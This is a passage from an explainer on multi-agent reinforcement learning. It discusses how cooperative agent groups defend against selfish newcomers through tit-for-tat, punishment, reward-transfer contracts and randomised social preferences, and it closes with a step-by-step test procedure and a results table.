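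Other models of evolving preferences are less favourable. Torsell reports that in Kim and Lee's (2023) study of a similar bargaining game, inequity aversion evolved when players knew their partner's type, but not reliably when they were uncertain of it. Gueth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, argue that which preferences remain stable depends on the whole mix of games a population plays. A designer therefore can't assume that a preference that did well in one training game will survive in deployment.

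### Reciprocity and conditional cooperation

The best-known defence against a defector is to cooperate only with agents that cooperate. An agent using tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it earns 99 points against an agent that always defects, which earns 103. If the defector had cooperated throughout, each would have earned 300. A selfish newcomer that learns can therefore discover that it earns more by cooperating.

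Tit-for-tat also has drawbacks. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, each then copies the other's last move, and their payoffs alternate between 4 and 0. Their average payoff falls from 3 to 2 until another mistake restores cooperation. Willis and colleagues add that players often can't tell when a partner is doing less than its share, which gives the partner an incentive to do less if it can avoid detection.

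Melting Pot contains a harsher form of reciprocity. Some of its Prisoner's Dilemma bots cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect against everybody, including other bots, for the rest of the episode. Others do so after a single defection. A selfish A3C visitor scored 52.3 among the more tolerant bots and 32.9 among the stricter ones, while a prosocial visitor scored about 9 in both cases. Stricter retaliation cut the selfish visitor's return by more than a third, but it still scored far higher than the prosocial visitor.

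Sharing a resource makes it harder to punish one player without hurting the others. In the water-supply example with one newcomer that never helps, suppose one of the four residents stops helping in protest. The newcomer's reward drops from 10 to 9, but each of the other three residents also loses 1, and the protester gains 2. If all four residents refuse to help until the newcomer does, everyone gets 0. A newcomer that understood this threat would help, since it would then earn 8. If the newcomer's policy is fixed, refusing to help can't change its behavior, and each resident would lose 7.

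Conditional cooperation can also make a group less efficient even when nobody is selfish. One of the Clean Up bots cleans only if at least two other agents are cleaning. Two cleaners are usually enough, but if one of the other two leaves to eat, the bot stops as well. So the group must keep three agents at the river or be left with one, which can't clean fast enough.

### Punishment

Punishment can be aimed at one agent even when the resource is shared. A single envious agent could protect the orchard in Harvest by fining the others, although the fines used up much of the benefit. Fines may not stop a newcomer with a frozen policy from eating, no matter how large they are, because they only take away reward and the newcomer can't learn from the loss. A beam that removes its target from play for a while gives the apples time to regrow whether or not the target learns.

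Willis and colleagues warn that selfish agents can also use punishments against cooperators. The aggressive harvesters in Melting Pot did this by firing their beams at residents while stripping the orchard. A designer who adds a punishment to an environment therefore has to test what happens when newcomers use it, as well as when the group does. Residents also need practice in using it. Another Melting Pot game, in which players claim territory, includes an aggressive visitor to catch groups that had learned to divide the land fairly but had forgotten how to defend themselves.

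### Binding contracts

A contract that transfers rewards gives a selfish newcomer a reason to cooperate, while a preference changes only the agent that has it. Willis and colleagues designed reward transfer partly for groups of strangers, who can use it without knowing one another's history or sharing norms.

The newcomer still has to agree to sign the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the contract lets each player keep 60 per cent of its rewards. If the resident cooperates only with agents that have signed, the newcomer earns 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. But if the resident cooperates with everybody, the newcomer earns 4 by refusing and defecting. The contract therefore protects the group only if residents can check who has signed and treat those who haven't differently.

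When the resource is open to all, this may be impossible. Four residents at the water supply can exchange rewards among themselves, and the largest share each can keep is still one third. All four then have reason to help, and each earns 7, but the newcomer that hasn't signed the contract still gathers 10. The contract keeps the residents cooperating but doesn't stop the newcomer from free riding, so they would also need a way to keep it away from the water or make it give up some of its reward.

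### Training with varied preferences

Another approach is to prepare agents for selfish partners during training. Adding defectors isn't enough if the agent's reward stays the same, because an agent that weights its own and its partner's rewards equally would still prefer to cooperate with them.

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Baker randomly varies how much agents value one another's rewards and leaves the agents uncertain about it. An agent therefore can't rely on a partner sharing its interests and has an incentive to judge partners by their behaviour. As the title indicates, reciprocity and teams emerged from this training.

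The method gives up the main advantage of a common reward, which is that agents never have to work out whether others share their goals. They now have to learn several ways of behaving and when to use each, which takes more experience. They may also be unprepared for newcomers outside the range they trained on. Tests should therefore use types of partner held back from training, as Melting Pot does.

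### A test with newcomers

A designer can test a trained group as follows.

1. **Start with a cooperative stranger.** Train a second group separately under the same reward rule, and swap one of its members into the first group. Any loss comes from unfamiliar habits rather than selfishness. Repeat this with different residents leaving, in case the group depends on one specialist.
2. **Prepare two kinds of selfish newcomer.** One follows a fixed rule, such as never cleaning. The other learns from its own reward while playing with frozen copies of the residents. Melting Pot includes agents trained directly on a test in this way, but some of them failed to learn a good strategy, so one unsuccessful attacker doesn't prove that a group is safe.
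3. **Add one newcomer, then several.** Keep the total number of agents constant by removing residents. If the newcomers have to come on top of the existing group, compare the result with a cooperative group of the same larger size.
4. **Freeze the residents.** This measures how the policies would perform if the developer deployed them as they are.
5. **Let the residents learn.** Use the reward they will receive in deployment, and state whether it counts the newcomer's reward. Continue until the returns settle, since residents may at first lose reward while they learn a defence, or may slowly give up cooperating.
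6. **Record the newcomer's gain and the residents' loss.** The gain is what the selfish newcomer earns minus what the cooperative stranger earned in its place. The loss is the fall in the residents' average return between the same two tests. Record the lowest resident's return as well, because one cleaner may bear most of the loss.
7. **Remove the newcomer.** See whether cooperation recovers. Agents that never forgive a defection will go on punishing one another after the defector has gone.

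With one newcomer at the water supply, the newcomer gains 10 − 8 = 2 and each resident loses 8 − 7 = 1. With three newcomers that never help, each resident loses 6 and each newcomer also loses 3, although a newcomer still earns 3 more than a resident.

| Newcomer's gain | Residents' loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The newcomer is exploiting the group |
| Large | Small | The group can afford a free rider, at least in this number |
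| None or negative | Large | Cooperation has broken down, or the newcomer is destroying the resource |
| None or negative | Small | The group has a defence, or the task offers little to exploit |

Against a newcomer that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a resident that weights both rewards equally would get 3 less than it would with a cooperative newcomer, and the defector would get 1 more than a cooperative newcomer would. If the resident is inequity-averse, both it and the defector would get 2 less than under mutual cooperation once the resident has learned to defect.
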